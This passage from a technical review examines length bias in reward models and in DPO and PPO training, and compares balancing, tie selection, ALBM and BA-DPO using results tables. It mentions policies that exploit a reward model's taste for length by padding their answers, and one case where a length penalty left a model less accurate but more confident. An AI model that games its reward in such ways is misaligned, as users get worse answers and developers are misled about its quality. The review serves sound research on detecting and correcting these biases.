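| DPO, RRM without neutral pairs | 1,722 | 43.2% | 51.7% |

Answers became shorter and won more often, even without adjusting for length. This is stronger evidence for adding data than Kim and colleagues' results, because the reward model's average RewardBench score was far above chance and increased. However, scores improved in only two of the four categories.

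The last two rows show that removing the neutral pairs changed the mean length by one character and the win rates by less than a point, so nearly all of the improvement came from the pairs in which an on-topic response beats an off-topic one. Some of it may also come from longer training, because RRM trained for one pass over 2.4 million pairs and the standard model for one pass over 700,000. There is no comparison with equal numbers of training steps.

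Pairing across prompts assumes that a response written for another prompt is always worse than one written for the prompt itself. Liu and colleagues justify this by noting that even a rejected response is usually an acceptable attempt at its own prompt. The assumption can fail for harmful requests. If the rejected response gives dangerous instructions and the randomly selected one is a general refusal, the refusal is the better answer but is labeled as worse. Leaving refusals out of the random selection avoids this.

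### Choosing which ties to add

A tie changes the reward model more when the model scores the two responses further apart. If the scores are already equal, training on the tie has no effect. The correction to a score difference of m has size ½ tanh(m/2), which is 0.12 for a half-point difference and 0.38 for a two-point difference, and never exceeds 0.5.

*Selective Tie Learning*, published in October 2026 by Moya and colleagues, turns this into a selection method. The developer trains a model on the ordinary pairs, scores both responses in every candidate tie, and keeps the ties with the largest score differences in either direction. The developer then trains a new model from the original starting point on the ordinary pairs plus the selected ties, using a coin flip to label one response in each tie as preferred. Moya and colleagues prove that no other rule based only on score differences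 does better on average when the total weight on ties is small, under simplifying assumptions about how the irrelevant features vary.

They tested the method with DPO on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. One task was again to choose between hotels, with ties that changed seven irrelevant details. In the other, the safe response to a request was always better but also tended to contain more blue diamond emojis, and a tie compared the same safe response with and without them. The table gives accuracy on test pairs in which the irrelevant feature pointed the wrong way:

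| | Hotels | Emojis |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ties chosen at random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| 500 ties with the largest score differences | 92.1% | 68.4% |
| All 2,000 ties | 95.3% | 75.5% |

Without ties, accuracy on the hotel task was 30.5%. A more compute-intensive method, which estimates each tie's effect from the model's gradients, did about as well on hotels and worse on emojis. On test pairs that resembled the training data, using the full pool did not reduce accuracy on hotels but lowered it on emojis from 96.1% to 92.6%.

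Starting again from the original model is important if there are many ties. When Moya and colleagues instead continued training the finished model with all 2,000 ties, accuracy on the hotel task reached only 80.2%. Continued training did better with 100 ties, but the model remained at least as sensitive to the irrelevant details as before.

None of the language-model tests involved length. A program can delete an emoji or change a lobby's size without affecting anything else, but it can't double the length of an explanation without changing something else too. Failed rewrites are likely to have large score differences, so the selection method would tend to pick them. Suppose 100 of 2,000 ties have lost an important fact, and the reward model gives each of them a large score difference. Selecting the 500 ties with the largest differences could then include all 100, raising the failure rate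 from 5% to 20%. Training on them would teach the model to ignore the missing facts. The selected ties therefore need closer checking than a random sample from the pool.

RRM's filter works similarly, keeping neutral pairs only if the first model confidently prefers one response. But the theory behind *Selective Tie Learning* doesn't cover neutral pairs. The two responses in a neutral pair answer other prompts and usually differ in content as well as length, so training on them also affects the weights on content.

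### Cost, and the alternative of curating more data

The methods differ greatly in how much data they add and how much work they need beforehand:

| Method | Pairs added per original pair | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairing | 0.25 | none |
| RRM | 2.4 | scoring 4.9 million candidate pairs |
| Rewriting, Kim and colleagues | 8 (for the 50,000 sampled pairs) | 945,000 rewrites, a classifier and a reference model |
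| Selected ties, 500 of 2,000 | 0.1 | one baseline model, making 2,000 ties and scoring them |

Singhal and colleagues report a training speed of about two GPU-hours per 10,000 pairs. At that speed, random pairing on Stack's 100,000 pairs adds only five GPU-hours. RRM makes training more than three times as long. For rewriting, the human checks may cost more than the computing.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* instead collects far more natural comparisons and selects the reliable ones. In the first stage, people verify labels and guide language models that act as judges. The second stage applies the resulting judgments at scale. Together, the two stages selected 26 million pairs from 40 million. The eight reward models trained on these pairs range from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The 1.7-billion-parameter model beats the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model on average, and the best 8-billion-parameter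 model ranks first among open reward models on all seven benchmarks tested, including RM-Bench.

Such a varied collection gives a reward model many features to learn besides length, and reliable labels make those features easier to learn. But it doesn't guarantee that the model will be neutral about length. In the mathematics test described earlier, three of these models became less likely to prefer a correct solution once it was padded. Natural comparisons rarely include the same correct answer at two lengths, so a model may learn little about how to score padding even from millions of them. A developer who starts from a model like this could make a few hundred ties by pairing checked solutions with their padded versions. These ties would target the remaining bias directly and work equally well whether the model favours or penalises length.

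## What balancing costs in accuracy

Two studies balanced length within bins of 10 tokens and compared reward models trained on the balanced data with models trained on all the pairs. In most of their experiments, balancing nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length, but accuracy on unbalanced test data fell by 3 to 9 points. Whether that drop matters depends on how the standard model reached its higher accuracy.

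### Accuracy against the length heuristic

These are the results of Singhal and colleagues, with the length-heuristic accuracy of each collection for comparison:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-heuristic accuracy | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Standard reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Balanced reward model | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Change (points) | −8.9 | −8.1 | −6.9 |
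| Balanced model minus length heuristic (points) | −3.1 | +2.3 | +10.0 |
| Reward-length correlation | 0.72 → −0.13 | 0.55 → −0.09 | 0.67 → 0.62 |

On WebGPT, the balanced model is less accurate than always picking the longer answer. With 1,600 test pairs, the standard error of its accuracy is 1.2 points, so it is only about two standard errors better than guessing.

The length heuristic is a hard baseline for a balanced model to beat, though, because the test pairs still favour longer responses and a model that ignores length can't benefit from that. Its natural baseline is chance, or 50%. By that measure the Stack result is quite good, because the balanced model beats chance by 11.9 points, slightly more than the 10.4 points by which the standard model beats the length heuristic. Singhal and colleagues take Stack as a sign that reward models can learn features independent of length.

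They trained each model until its accuracy on these same test sets stopped rising, and mention that convergence took longer for some of the altered datasets. An unbalanced test set slightly favours checkpoints that rely on length, so this stopping rule isn't neutral between the two kinds of model.

### Why the correlation survived on RLCD

Balancing hardly changed the correlation on RLCD, and Singhal and colleagues say only that the bias there may be harder to eliminate. Wide bins relative to RLCD's short responses may explain a little of it. The training objective gives a better clue. If a reward model can raise or lower its scores in proportion to length, then at the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss

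$$\mathbb{E}\big[(z-p)\,\lvert\Delta\ell\rvert\big]=0$$

Here |Δℓ| is the length difference in a pair, z is 1 if the longer response won and 0 if it lost, and p is the model's probability that the longer response wins. In balanced data, z averages one half at every length difference, so the average of p, weighted by |Δℓ|, must also be one half. A fully trained model therefore can't favour longer responses on average across its balanced training pairs.

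So either training stopped short of the minimum, or the correlation comes from responses unlike those in the training pairs. The second explanation is quite plausible for RLCD. Singhal and colleagues computed the correlation on eight ordinary answers from one model to the same prompt, whereas one response in each training pair came from a model given instructions such as "generate unhelpful outputs". A reward model trained on such pairs learns to recognize signs of a willing, helpful answer, such as an extra suggestion or a follow-up question. Ordinary answers with more of these signs will usually be longer, so the model could score longer answers higher without directly rewarding length. Scoring the same answers with and without padding would test this, but Singhal and colleagues didn't do it.

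In related work, Li and colleagues trained a reward model so that its internal representations would contain as little information as possible about which response was longer. The correlation between score and length on RM-Bench fell only from 0.533 to 0.468. This correlation pools different prompts, so the result isn't directly comparable, but it also suggests that part of such a correlation comes from the responses themselves and not from a preference for length.

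Singhal and colleagues have some evidence for a different explanation. They removed the RLCD pairs on which the model had stayed unsure and trained on the rest. The pattern of confidence kept the same shape, which they interpret as a sign that a few pairs tend to teach the model a strong length correlation. Balancing equalises the counts in each bin, but those few pairs could still dominate training.

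Lamparth and colleagues argue that overly strong correction is an implausible cause of the losses on RLCD, because the correlation with length remained after balancing. In their view, the remaining explanations are that balancing removed an informative part of the length preference or that the model shifted to another unreliable feature. But this argument assumes that the correlation measures how much the model relies on length. If helpful content produces most of the correlation, balancing could have removed a large direct preference for length while barely changing the correlation.

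### A second study, with smaller losses on WebGPT

Bu and colleagues repeated the procedure with newer base models. Their main experiment uses WebGPT and Vicuna-7B, a version of Llama 2 trained on user-shared conversations. They also tried two other base models, apparently on WebGPT too, and two other test sets, including RM-static, a subset of Anthropic's dialogue data.

| Base model and test data | Standard | Balanced | Change (points) | Correlation |
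|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, WebGPT | 62.2% | 59.1% | −3.2 | 0.51 → −0.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | 64.5% | 61.0% | −3.6 | 0.44 → 0.12 |
| Vicuna-13B | 63.3% | 57.6% | −5.7 | 0.27 → −0.04 |
| Vicuna-7B, RM-static | 63.4% | 63.3% | −0.1 | 0.66 → 0.32 |
| Vicuna-7B, Stack | 60.7% | 54.2% | −6.5 | 0.36 → −0.05 |

The correlations are rank correlations between score and length, so they aren't directly comparable with the within-prompt figures of Singhal and colleagues. Bu and colleagues describe RM-static and Stack as out-of-domain tests, which implies that they trained those models on WebGPT alone. That would explain why their standard model reaches only 60.7% accuracy on Stack, while the one Singhal and colleagues trained on Stack reaches 70%.

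The two studies disagree most on WebGPT, even though they used the same bin width and reported nearly the same standard accuracy. One balanced model scored 3.1 points below the length heuristic, and the other scored 3.4 points above it. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain this 6.5-point gap. The difference in base models could explain it, as could variation between training runs, since each result appears to come from a single run. Whatever the cause, balancing WebGPT doesn't inevitably produce the near-chance accuracy that Singhal and colleagues found. Using a larger model doesn't reliably reduce the loss either, since Vicuna-13B lost more accuracy than Vicuna-7B.

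RM-static is the exception in the table. Balancing halved the correlation there with almost no loss of accuracy, but a correlation of 0.32 remained, so the model was probably still somewhat biased toward longer responses.

### Errors on longer-chosen and shorter-chosen pairs

Bu and colleagues also report how often each model fails on "length-neutral" and "length-sensitive" data. Pairs count as length-neutral if the shorter response was chosen, and all others, including the few of equal length, count as length-sensitive.

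The table includes ODIN and adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), the method Bu and colleagues propose. The last column is the accuracy with both groups weighted equally, calculated from the failure rates.

| WebGPT, Vicuna-7B | Failures, shorter-chosen | Failures, longer-chosen | Accuracy | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.2% | 19.5% | 62.2% | 58.2% |
| Balanced | 37.2% | 44.3% | 59.1% | 59.2% |
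| ODIN | 39.1% | 45.1% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| ALBM | 46.6% | 30.5% | 63.2% | 61.5% |

Balancing lowered overall accuracy by 3.2 points but raised the average accuracy of the two groups by 1.0 point. That gain is probably within the noise, but nothing in these figures suggests that the balanced model became worse at telling good answers from bad. It did overcorrect somewhat, since it now fails more often when the longer response was chosen.

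The failure rates don't quite match the accuracies. They reproduce the standard model's reported accuracy if the chosen response is longer in 59% of the test pairs, but the share would have to be 53% for the balanced model, 50% for ODIN and 61% for ALBM. Bu and colleagues don't explain the difference, though they may have computed the failure rates and accuracies on different samples. If the share is 55.7%, which is the accuracy of always picking the longer response on WebGPT, the mismatch is at most 1.5 points. That is small compared with the 25-point shifts within the groups, but too large to ignore when the drop in accuracy is only 3.2 points.

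### Lost data

Balancing discards pairs, and a model trained on fewer pairs will usually be less accurate, whatever the lengths of the responses. Neither study compared against a model trained on a random subsample of equal size, which would isolate the effect of having fewer pairs because the subsample keeps the original length imbalance.

Other experiments suggest that the effect is small. When Qi and colleagues cut the Skywork training set to a random tenth, accuracy on RewardBench fell by 6.2 points, from 78.1% to 71.9%. If each tenfold reduction lowers accuracy by the same amount, discarding 11% of WebGPT would lower it by about 0.3 points, discarding 26% of RLCD by about 0.8, and discarding half the data by only 1.9. These figures are rough because they come from a different model and benchmark, and because 11% and 26% are minimums and the true shares are somewhat higher.

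Singhal and colleagues' confidence filter kept only about half the pairs, but models trained on those pairs still reached 58.8% accuracy on WebGPT and 77.2% on RLCD, well above the balanced models. The filtered models kept most of their correlation with length, which probably mattered more than the number of pairs.

Balancing removes more pairs with large length differences than with small ones, and a plain random subsample doesn't reproduce this. A better control, which requires one more training run, takes as many pairs from each length-difference bin as balancing kept there, but picks them at random regardless of whether the longer or shorter response was preferred. The control and the balanced data then have the same size and the same mix of length differences, so any remaining gap in accuracy comes from the balance itself.

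### Lost credit for length

As explained in the section on test sets, a preference for longer responses adds (2p − 1)g points to the average accuracy of the longer-chosen and shorter-chosen groups, where p is the share of longer-chosen pairs and g is half the difference in accuracy between the two groups.

For the Vicuna-7B models on WebGPT, balancing changed g from +22.4 to −3.6 points. With p at 55.7%, that change lowers accuracy by 3.0 points, and the higher group average raises it by 1.0. The predicted drop is therefore 1.9 points after rounding. The reported drop is 3.2, and the inconsistent failure rates account for the difference. In this experiment, lost credit for length can explain essentially the whole drop.

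Singhal and colleagues don't report accuracy by group, but the formula limits how much credit was there to lose. The most that a preference for length can earn is the amount by which the length heuristic beats chance:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most that a length preference can earn (points) | 5.7 | 9.6 | 13.1 |
| Accuracy lost through balancing (points) | 8.9 | 8.1 | 6.9 |

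On Stack and RLCD, lost credit could in principle explain the whole drop, but only if the standard models relied very heavily on length. On WebGPT, it couldn't explain the whole drop even if the standard model only compared lengths, unless the balanced model strongly favoured shorter answers. If the tilt changed as much as it did for Vicuna-7B, lost credit accounts for about 3 of the 8.9 points. Lost data accounts for a few tenths of a point more. More than half the drop on WebGPT is still unexplained, and poor convergence is a plausible cause, since Bu and colleagues did much better with the same data.

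Reporting the average of the two groups beside the overall accuracy avoids this problem.

### Lost legitimate preference

The remaining possibility is that some of the longer responses were better and balancing taught the model to undervalue them. Accuracy alone can't distinguish this from lost credit, because in both cases the model stops picking the longer response in pairs where the annotator picked it.

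In the earlier example with 1,000 pairs, balancing reduces the accuracy of a model that uses only length from 57.5% to 50%. The drop is the same whether the longer answers won because they were better or because annotators liked long text, so it can't be used to tell the two apart.

Balancing can also harm a reward model without lowering its accuracy. When annotators judge quality and the model can detect it, balancing makes the model subtract 0.30 points from the longer answer. The model still adds 1.10 points to the better answer, so it ranks every pair as before and its accuracy stays at 75%. But policy training depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, so a policy could still learn to write answers that are too short.

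Someone has to read the answers to tell whether the drop in accuracy is a real loss. The most informative test pairs are those that the standard model gets right and the balanced model gets wrong. They make up at least a quarter of the pairs in the half of WebGPT where the longer answer was chosen. Reviewers who don't know the labels can judge whether the longer answer contains something that the question called for. The loss is real if it usually does, but if the extra length is mostly padding, the standard model was picking the right answer because it was longer.

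### Should a reward model keep some preference for length?

Bu and colleagues hold that balancing and ODIN lose accuracy because they treat length the same way for every question. ALBM instead values length according to the prompt, with a quality score r_q, a length score r_ℓ and a weight g that depends only on the prompt:

$$r(x,y) = r_q(x,y) + g(x)\,r_\ell(x,y)$$

Training pushes the length score to correlate with response length and the quality score to be uncorrelated with response length. The model learns g from the preference labels.

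Bu and colleagues tested whether g works as intended by taking questions from several Reddit forums and lengthening one response while shortening the other. They then compared accuracy when the chosen response had been lengthened with accuracy when it had been shortened. The standard model depended heavily on length in every forum, and ODIN depended on it much less. ALBM tended to depend more on length in forums where human ratings correlated more strongly with length.

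The best evidence for their position is that ALBM is more accurate than the balanced model in all five settings, by 1.9 to 5.3 points. On WebGPT it also has the highest average across the two groups. The comparison with the standard model is weaker evidence, since ALBM is more accurate on WebGPT and RM-static but less accurate on Stack and with both of the other base models. Because g comes from the labels, it will also reflect any habit annotators have of rewarding length on certain kinds of questions.

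Zhao and colleagues' method also lowered accuracy on longer-chosen pairs, but they argue that this trade-off "is not a degradation of discriminative ability". A model that ranked purely by length would be right on every longer-chosen pair regardless of content, so a lower score there can mean that the model has stopped relying on length. They support this with results from policies trained on the corrected model's labels. For Qwen2.5-7B, the score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, rose from 4.44 to 4.82, and accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 17.4% to 19.0%.

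That answers the general objection well, but it doesn't justify balancing. Their method lost only 0.4 points of overall accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B, and balancing usually loses far more. They also concede that human preferences may not be entirely independent of length, because people often favour detailed answers and sometimes ask for them.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the reward model can detect what makes a longer answer better. If it can, length adds little as a separate signal, and accuracy doesn't fall under Fein and colleagues' standard that length shouldn't affect the reward once correctness is fixed. If it can't, length is a useful stand-in on pairs like those in the training data, but a policy can easily exploit it by adding words without adding information. Accuracy on existing pairs therefore overstates how useful a preference for length is in policy training. This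 is a reason to remove most of the preference even if accuracy falls somewhat, and to use separate targets for types of prompt where checked labels show that fuller answers are better.

### Newer comparisons

Recent work rarely includes balancing as a baseline. Zhao and colleagues compare their method with a length penalty and ODIN, and Li and colleagues compare theirs with a length penalty, ALBM and two other model-based methods. Lamparth and colleagues survey 30 works on correcting reward models and related preference training, and they list balancing results only from the two studies above.

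The closest newer experiment concerns formatting. Li and colleagues added artificial pairs, about 2% of the total, to a set of 71,600 pairs. In each artificial pair, a response with bold type or a list wrongly beat a plain version. A standard reward model trained on this data preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. Removing the artificial pairs brought both figures to within 3 points of 50%, but accuracy fell by 3.7 to 7.6 points on the four parts of a filtered RewardBench. Li and colleagues conclude that simply removing biased pairs harms what the model learns. But losing 2% of the data can't explain so large a fall, and the removed labels were false anyway. Perhaps formatted answers win more often in RewardBench, so the model scored lower once it stopped favoring formatting, just as a balanced model can score lower because it no longer favors length. The fall may also be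 due to variation between training runs.

More accuracy comparisons couldn't establish that a correction worked, according to a proof by Lamparth and colleagues. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test data, so every possible test score is identical, even one based on the true quality of each response. Only the starting policy differs. After training, one policy has improved without side effects, one has improved but picked up a side effect, one has shifted to a different bias, and one has become worse through overcorrection. The proof uses a simplified linear setting and shows only that such cases exist, so accuracy can still be informative in practice. Establishing that a correction worked requires a policy that has been optimised against the corrected reward model.

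## Whether policies still learn to write longer answers

Policies trained against length-balanced reward models write shorter answers than policies trained against standard ones, but how much shorter is hard to predict. In two of the three comparisons that include a standard reward model, the answers ended up shorter than the starting model's. In the third they still grew, though by less than usual. Singhal and colleagues ran two of these comparisons and Bu and colleagues the other, all with PPO:

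| | Singhal and colleagues, Stack | Singhal and colleagues, RLCD | Bu and colleagues, WebGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length, starting model | 203 | 59 | 198 |
| Mean length, standard reward | 257 | 94 | 261 |
| Mean length, balanced reward | 148 | 82 | 125 |
| Starting model against standard policy | wins 42% | wins 37% | wins 16%, loses 50% |
| Balanced policy against standard policy | wins 57% | wins 44% | wins 25%, loses 45% |

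Singhal and colleagues give lengths in tokens. Bu and colleagues don't state a unit, but it is presumably the same.

Balancing had its best result on Stack, where the balanced policy's answers were 42% shorter than the standard policy's and still won 57% of simulated comparisons. However, Singhal and colleagues cut off answers at 256 tokens, and the standard policy's answers averaged 257, so nearly all of them ran into the limit. Many must have stopped mid-sentence, so the balanced policy may have won partly by finishing its answers. Finishing answers can't be the only way to beat the standard policy, because the policy trained with random pairing also ran into the limit and won 58%.

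On RLCD, balancing removed only 12 of the 35 tokens that standard PPO added, which fits the 0.62 correlation with length that remained in the reward model. The balanced policy lost to the standard one, but by less than the starting model did, so it probably still improved on the starting model.

Singhal and colleagues report no balanced policy for WebGPT. Elsewhere in the paper, a blank entry means that PPO failed to raise the reward. PPO may have failed here too, since the balanced reward model was barely better than chance.

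Bu and colleagues trained a balanced policy on WebGPT, and its answers were 37% shorter than the starting model's. On test prompts where annotators had chosen the longer response, the balanced policy won 20% of comparisons with the standard policy and lost 56%. Where they had chosen the shorter one, it won 30% and lost 34%, a nearly even result with answers that were on average less than half as long. The policies trained with ODIN and ALBM stayed closer to the starting length, at 206 and 228, and did better overall. ODIN won 28% and lost 31%, while ALBM won 37% and lost 28%. Balancing therefore seems to have shortened answers too much on WebGPT, though GPT-4o was the judge and may have undervalued the short answers.

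### ChatGLM's answers after balancing

Hou and colleagues trained two sizes of ChatGLM after balancing their preference data in buckets. These are the mean response lengths in tokens:

| | ChatGLM-6B | ChatGLM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 255.3 | 305.6 |
| After PPO | 237.4 | 379.6 |
| After DPO | 427.5 | 410.9 |

They write that all their models produced longer answers than before. PPO did lengthen the 32B model's answers by 24%, but it shortened the 6B model's by 7%. They published no policy trained on unbalanced data, so we can't tell whether balancing kept the 32B model's answers from getting even longer.

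The answers improved as well as getting longer. In a human evaluation with 400 Chinese instructions, the 32B PPO model won 30% of comparisons with its starting model and lost 15%. The lead was largest in creative writing (40% against 8%) and almost absent in mathematics (16% against 14%). Hou and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the creative-writing improvement in the GPT-4 evaluation. But a better score didn't require longer answers. On AlignBench, a set of open-ended Chinese questions graded by GPT-4, the 6B PPO model scored 4.90 and the DPO model 4.80, although the PPO model's answers were 44% shorter.

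DPO lengthened answers most at both sizes. Hou and colleagues used the reward model to build the DPO pairs. Balancing a reward model's training data doesn't balance the pairs it later labels, and they describe no separate step for balancing those.

### Why length still moves

A small length preference in either direction can have a large effect on a policy. In the earlier example, balancing made the reward model subtract 0.30 points from the longer of two equally good answers. With β at 0.04, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the shorter answer over the longer one by about 1,800, though PPO stops well before that point. Answer length can still change substantially when the correlation is near zero. On Stack, the balanced reward model had a correlation of −0.09, and the policy's answers shrank by 27%.

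The policy can also write answers outside the range of lengths that the reward model learned from. RLCD's training responses averaged 45 tokens, while the balanced policy's responses averaged 82. Few pairs in such data show when an answer becomes too long, so the reward model mostly extrapolates when it scores these longer answers.

Token limits can cause a similar problem even when the reward model is sound. Singhal and colleagues limited answers to 156 tokens during PPO on WebGPT and RLCD, but to 256 during testing. The standard WebGPT policy averaged 230 tokens in the test, so much of its output was longer than anything PPO had rewarded. A policy that keeps hitting the limit in training is rewarded for unfinished text, so training does little to teach it when to stop. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, says that in reinforcement learning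 on mathematics, answers became longer on average when the developers left cut-off answers out of the updates, because the policy no longer learned from failed answers that ran too long.

A policy can also lengthen its answers for better reasons. A reward model can give higher scores to content that takes more words to express without rewarding length itself, as may have happened on RLCD. Balancing doesn't prevent this kind of lengthening, which often shouldn't be prevented.

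Finally, two policies can differ in length because one reward model gives rewards on a larger scale. Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it. If balancing halves the spread of the scores, PPO behaves as if β had doubled, and the policy stays closer to the starting model in length and other respects. Bu and colleagues compared their policies at the same training step, which doesn't correct for this. It would be fairer to compare policies that have moved equally far from the starting model, measured by KL divergence.

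### Longer answers after DPO

With the unbalanced data of Singhal and colleagues, DPO lengthened answers on WebGPT, Stack (from 203 to 248 tokens), and RLCD (from 59 to 68 tokens). Some of the growth comes from the preference labels and some from how DPO calculates its loss.

DPO treats the change in a response's log-probability since the start of training as its reward, and adds up this change over all the tokens. The difference between the chosen response y⁺ and the rejected response y⁻ is

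$$\Delta = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y^+|} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+_t)} \;-\; \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y^-|} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-_t)}$$

where each probability is conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens. Suppose the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100, β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of every token in both by 0.05. The chosen response then leads by 1.0 points purely because it is longer. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) argues that DPO overrates long chosen responses and underrates short ones in this way. The paper's method, SamPO, compares equal numbers of tokens from the two responses.

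The effect reverses if training has lowered the log-probability of every token by 0.05. The longer chosen response then trails by 1.0 points, the loss on the pair is 1.31 instead of 0.31, and DPO makes a larger update toward the longer response. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) found this pattern in 1,000 randomly selected pairs, with a larger loss when the chosen response was longer.

Dividing each sum by the number of tokens removes this dependence on length. *Limite 1B* (2026) and *Olmo 3* both use this length-normalised loss. In the example, the two averages are equal, so the difference is zero whether the change is positive or negative. But normalisation doesn't change the labels, and a policy can still learn from them that annotators or AI judges tend to choose fuller answers.

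*Olmo 3* gives the clearest recent evidence that the data still matter after normalisation. In a fifth of the pairs that a GPT model judged, the chosen response was more than 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. The developers limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data, a loose form of length matching. The trained model's answers became substantially shorter, though *Olmo 3* gives no average lengths for this comparison. The model's scores on length-sensitive mathematics tests fell, but people who tried it almost always preferred it. It also improved more steadily during later reinforcement learning and ended with higher performance than a model that had started with better scores but no length control. For the 7B model, the developers suspect that concise answers made better use of the 8,000-token limit.

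The source of the labels also affects length. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared labels from GPT-4o with labels from a rule that always prefers the larger model's response. DPO on GPT-4o's labels produced answers about 200 characters longer than DPO on the rule's labels.

### Correcting the bias inside DPO

A developer can also leave the pairs unchanged and model the annotators' taste for length during training. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) adds a bonus for long responses to DPO's prediction of each vote, counting a response as long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. The method learns the size of the bonus along with the policy, then discards the bonus after training. In effect, this weights the pairs by length and adjusts the weights during training. Pairs where the long response won influence the policy less, because the bonus already accounts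 for part of the result, and pairs where the short response won influence it more.

They tested it on MultiPref, a set of about 31,000 judgments by 227 annotators. R-DPO, one of the alternatives they tried, puts a length penalty into the DPO loss. The "gap" in the table is how much better the policy predicts annotators' choices when one response is long than when neither is, in percentage points:

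| | Qwen2.5-0.5B, tokens | Gap | Llama-3.1-8B, tokens | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | +12.6 | 378 | +9.5 |
| SamPO | 421 | +8.8 | 383 | +6.1 |
| BA-DPO, one shared bonus | 341 | +1.9 | 344 | +3.4 |
| R-DPO | 311 | −4.0 | 317 | −3.8 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the added length. R-DPO removed more, but Ferrara and colleagues interpret its negative gap as a preference for shorter answers. This is plausible, but a gap of zero isn't necessarily ideal, since pairs that differ greatly in length may also differ more clearly in quality. Ferrara and colleagues also prove that it's impossible to tell from votes alone how much of a shared preference for length is bias and how much is quality, so the developer has to decide, just as they do when setting a balancing target.

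Length penalties are sensitive to their settings. The R-DPO results above use a quarter of the published strength, because the full strength reduced the 0.5B model's answers to 138 tokens. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), where the policy repeatedly generates new responses to train on, R-DPO shortened answers by only 6%.

### Shorter answers with new faults

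Making answers shorter can make them worse in ways that measuring length doesn't reveal. Lamparth and colleagues call one such failure "reward bias substitution", in which removing one bias from a reward shifts the policy towards another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt, and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. With the strongest penalty, mean length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Training without the penalty caused neither the drop in trivia accuracy nor the rise in confidence.

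A likely reason is that expressions of doubt take up space, so a policy under pressure to be brief drops them. Accuracy may also fall simply because a shorter answer leaves less room to work something out. The experiment used a length penalty, so it doesn't show that balancing has the same effect, but a balanced reward model that has come to favor short answers would apply similar pressure.

Ferrara and colleagues found a comparable shift in formatting. After adjusting for length, R-DPO at its published strength raised the share of answers with Markdown to 70%, compared with 62% after ordinary DPO and 58% in the starting model.

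### Judges that favour length

Most of these win rates come from language-model judges, which often favour longer answers. Hu and colleagues measured how much this inflates the apparent benefit of DPO. They compared Tülu 2 models before and after DPO, first against ordinary reference answers and then against references of similar length. The gain in win rate shrank from 4.7 to 3.2 points for the 7B model, from 6.5 to 5.1 for the 13B model and from 8.3 to 7.0 for the 70B model. Length therefore accounted for about a third of the smallest model's gain and a sixth of the largest one's.

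A reward model used as a judge can have the same fault. Ferrara and colleagues scored their policies with a 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model. Among the 8B policies, the scores followed length almost exactly, rising from 4.9 for the starting model to 6.7 for SamPO. But Fein and colleagues had found that related Skywork models penalise padded mathematics solutions, so a judge's behaviour on one kind of task does not reliably predict its behaviour on another.

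On Stack, the shorter answers won, even though a judge that favours length would have made balancing look worse than it was. On RLCD and in the WebGPT experiment of Bu and colleagues, the shorter answers lost, and the judge's bias could account for part of the loss. Neither study compared the balanced and standard policies at matched lengths, which would have helped to show whether it did.

Some measures favor short answers. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) notes that factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that are correct, can rise simply because the answer is short. Reporting the number of correct claims alongside precision shows when this has happened.

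The best check is to show people pairs of answers, one from each policy, in random order, and report the results separately for pairs of similar length. If the balanced policy wins at matched length but loses overall, its answers are good but perhaps too short. If it also loses at matched length, something besides length has gone wrong. However, if the two policies rarely write equally long answers to the same prompt, the pairs of similar length may not be typical.

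### What to monitor during training

A trial with best-of-n selection takes little compute and can reveal a problem before PPO starts. The developer samples 16 answers per prompt from the starting model, scores them with both the standard and the balanced reward model, and compares the length of each reward model's top-scoring answers with the average length of all 16. If the balanced model's top-scoring answers are consistently shorter than average, PPO will probably make the policy's answers shorter. The trial covers only lengths that the starting model already writes, so it doesn't replace monitoring during PPO.

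During training, the developer should generate answers to the same held-out prompts at regular intervals. Ferrara and colleagues use 300 prompts. If answer lengths have a standard deviation of about 150 tokens, the standard error of the average is about 9 tokens, which is small enough to detect a 10% change in answers of 300 tokens. As in the audit, the developer should also calculate the average length for each prompt type. Recording how many answers hit the token limit also helps, as does using the same limit in training, testing and deployment.

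The within-length reward gain of Singhal and colleagues, described in the first section, shows whether the policy is learning anything besides length. If the total reward keeps rising but the gain among answers of similar length stays flat, the policy is mostly adding or removing text. The measure becomes unreliable when few length buckets contain answers from both the starting model and the policy, but a change in length that large is itself a reason to look more closely.

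Tracking only length and reward can miss other faults that a policy picks up. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, stated confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), together with correctness. They also advise testing a corrected reward model with at least two starting models from different families, since the same correction can help one and harm another. Formatting is easy to track too, but its rate has to be compared between answers of equal length, because short answers have fewer places for headings and lists.

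### When to stop

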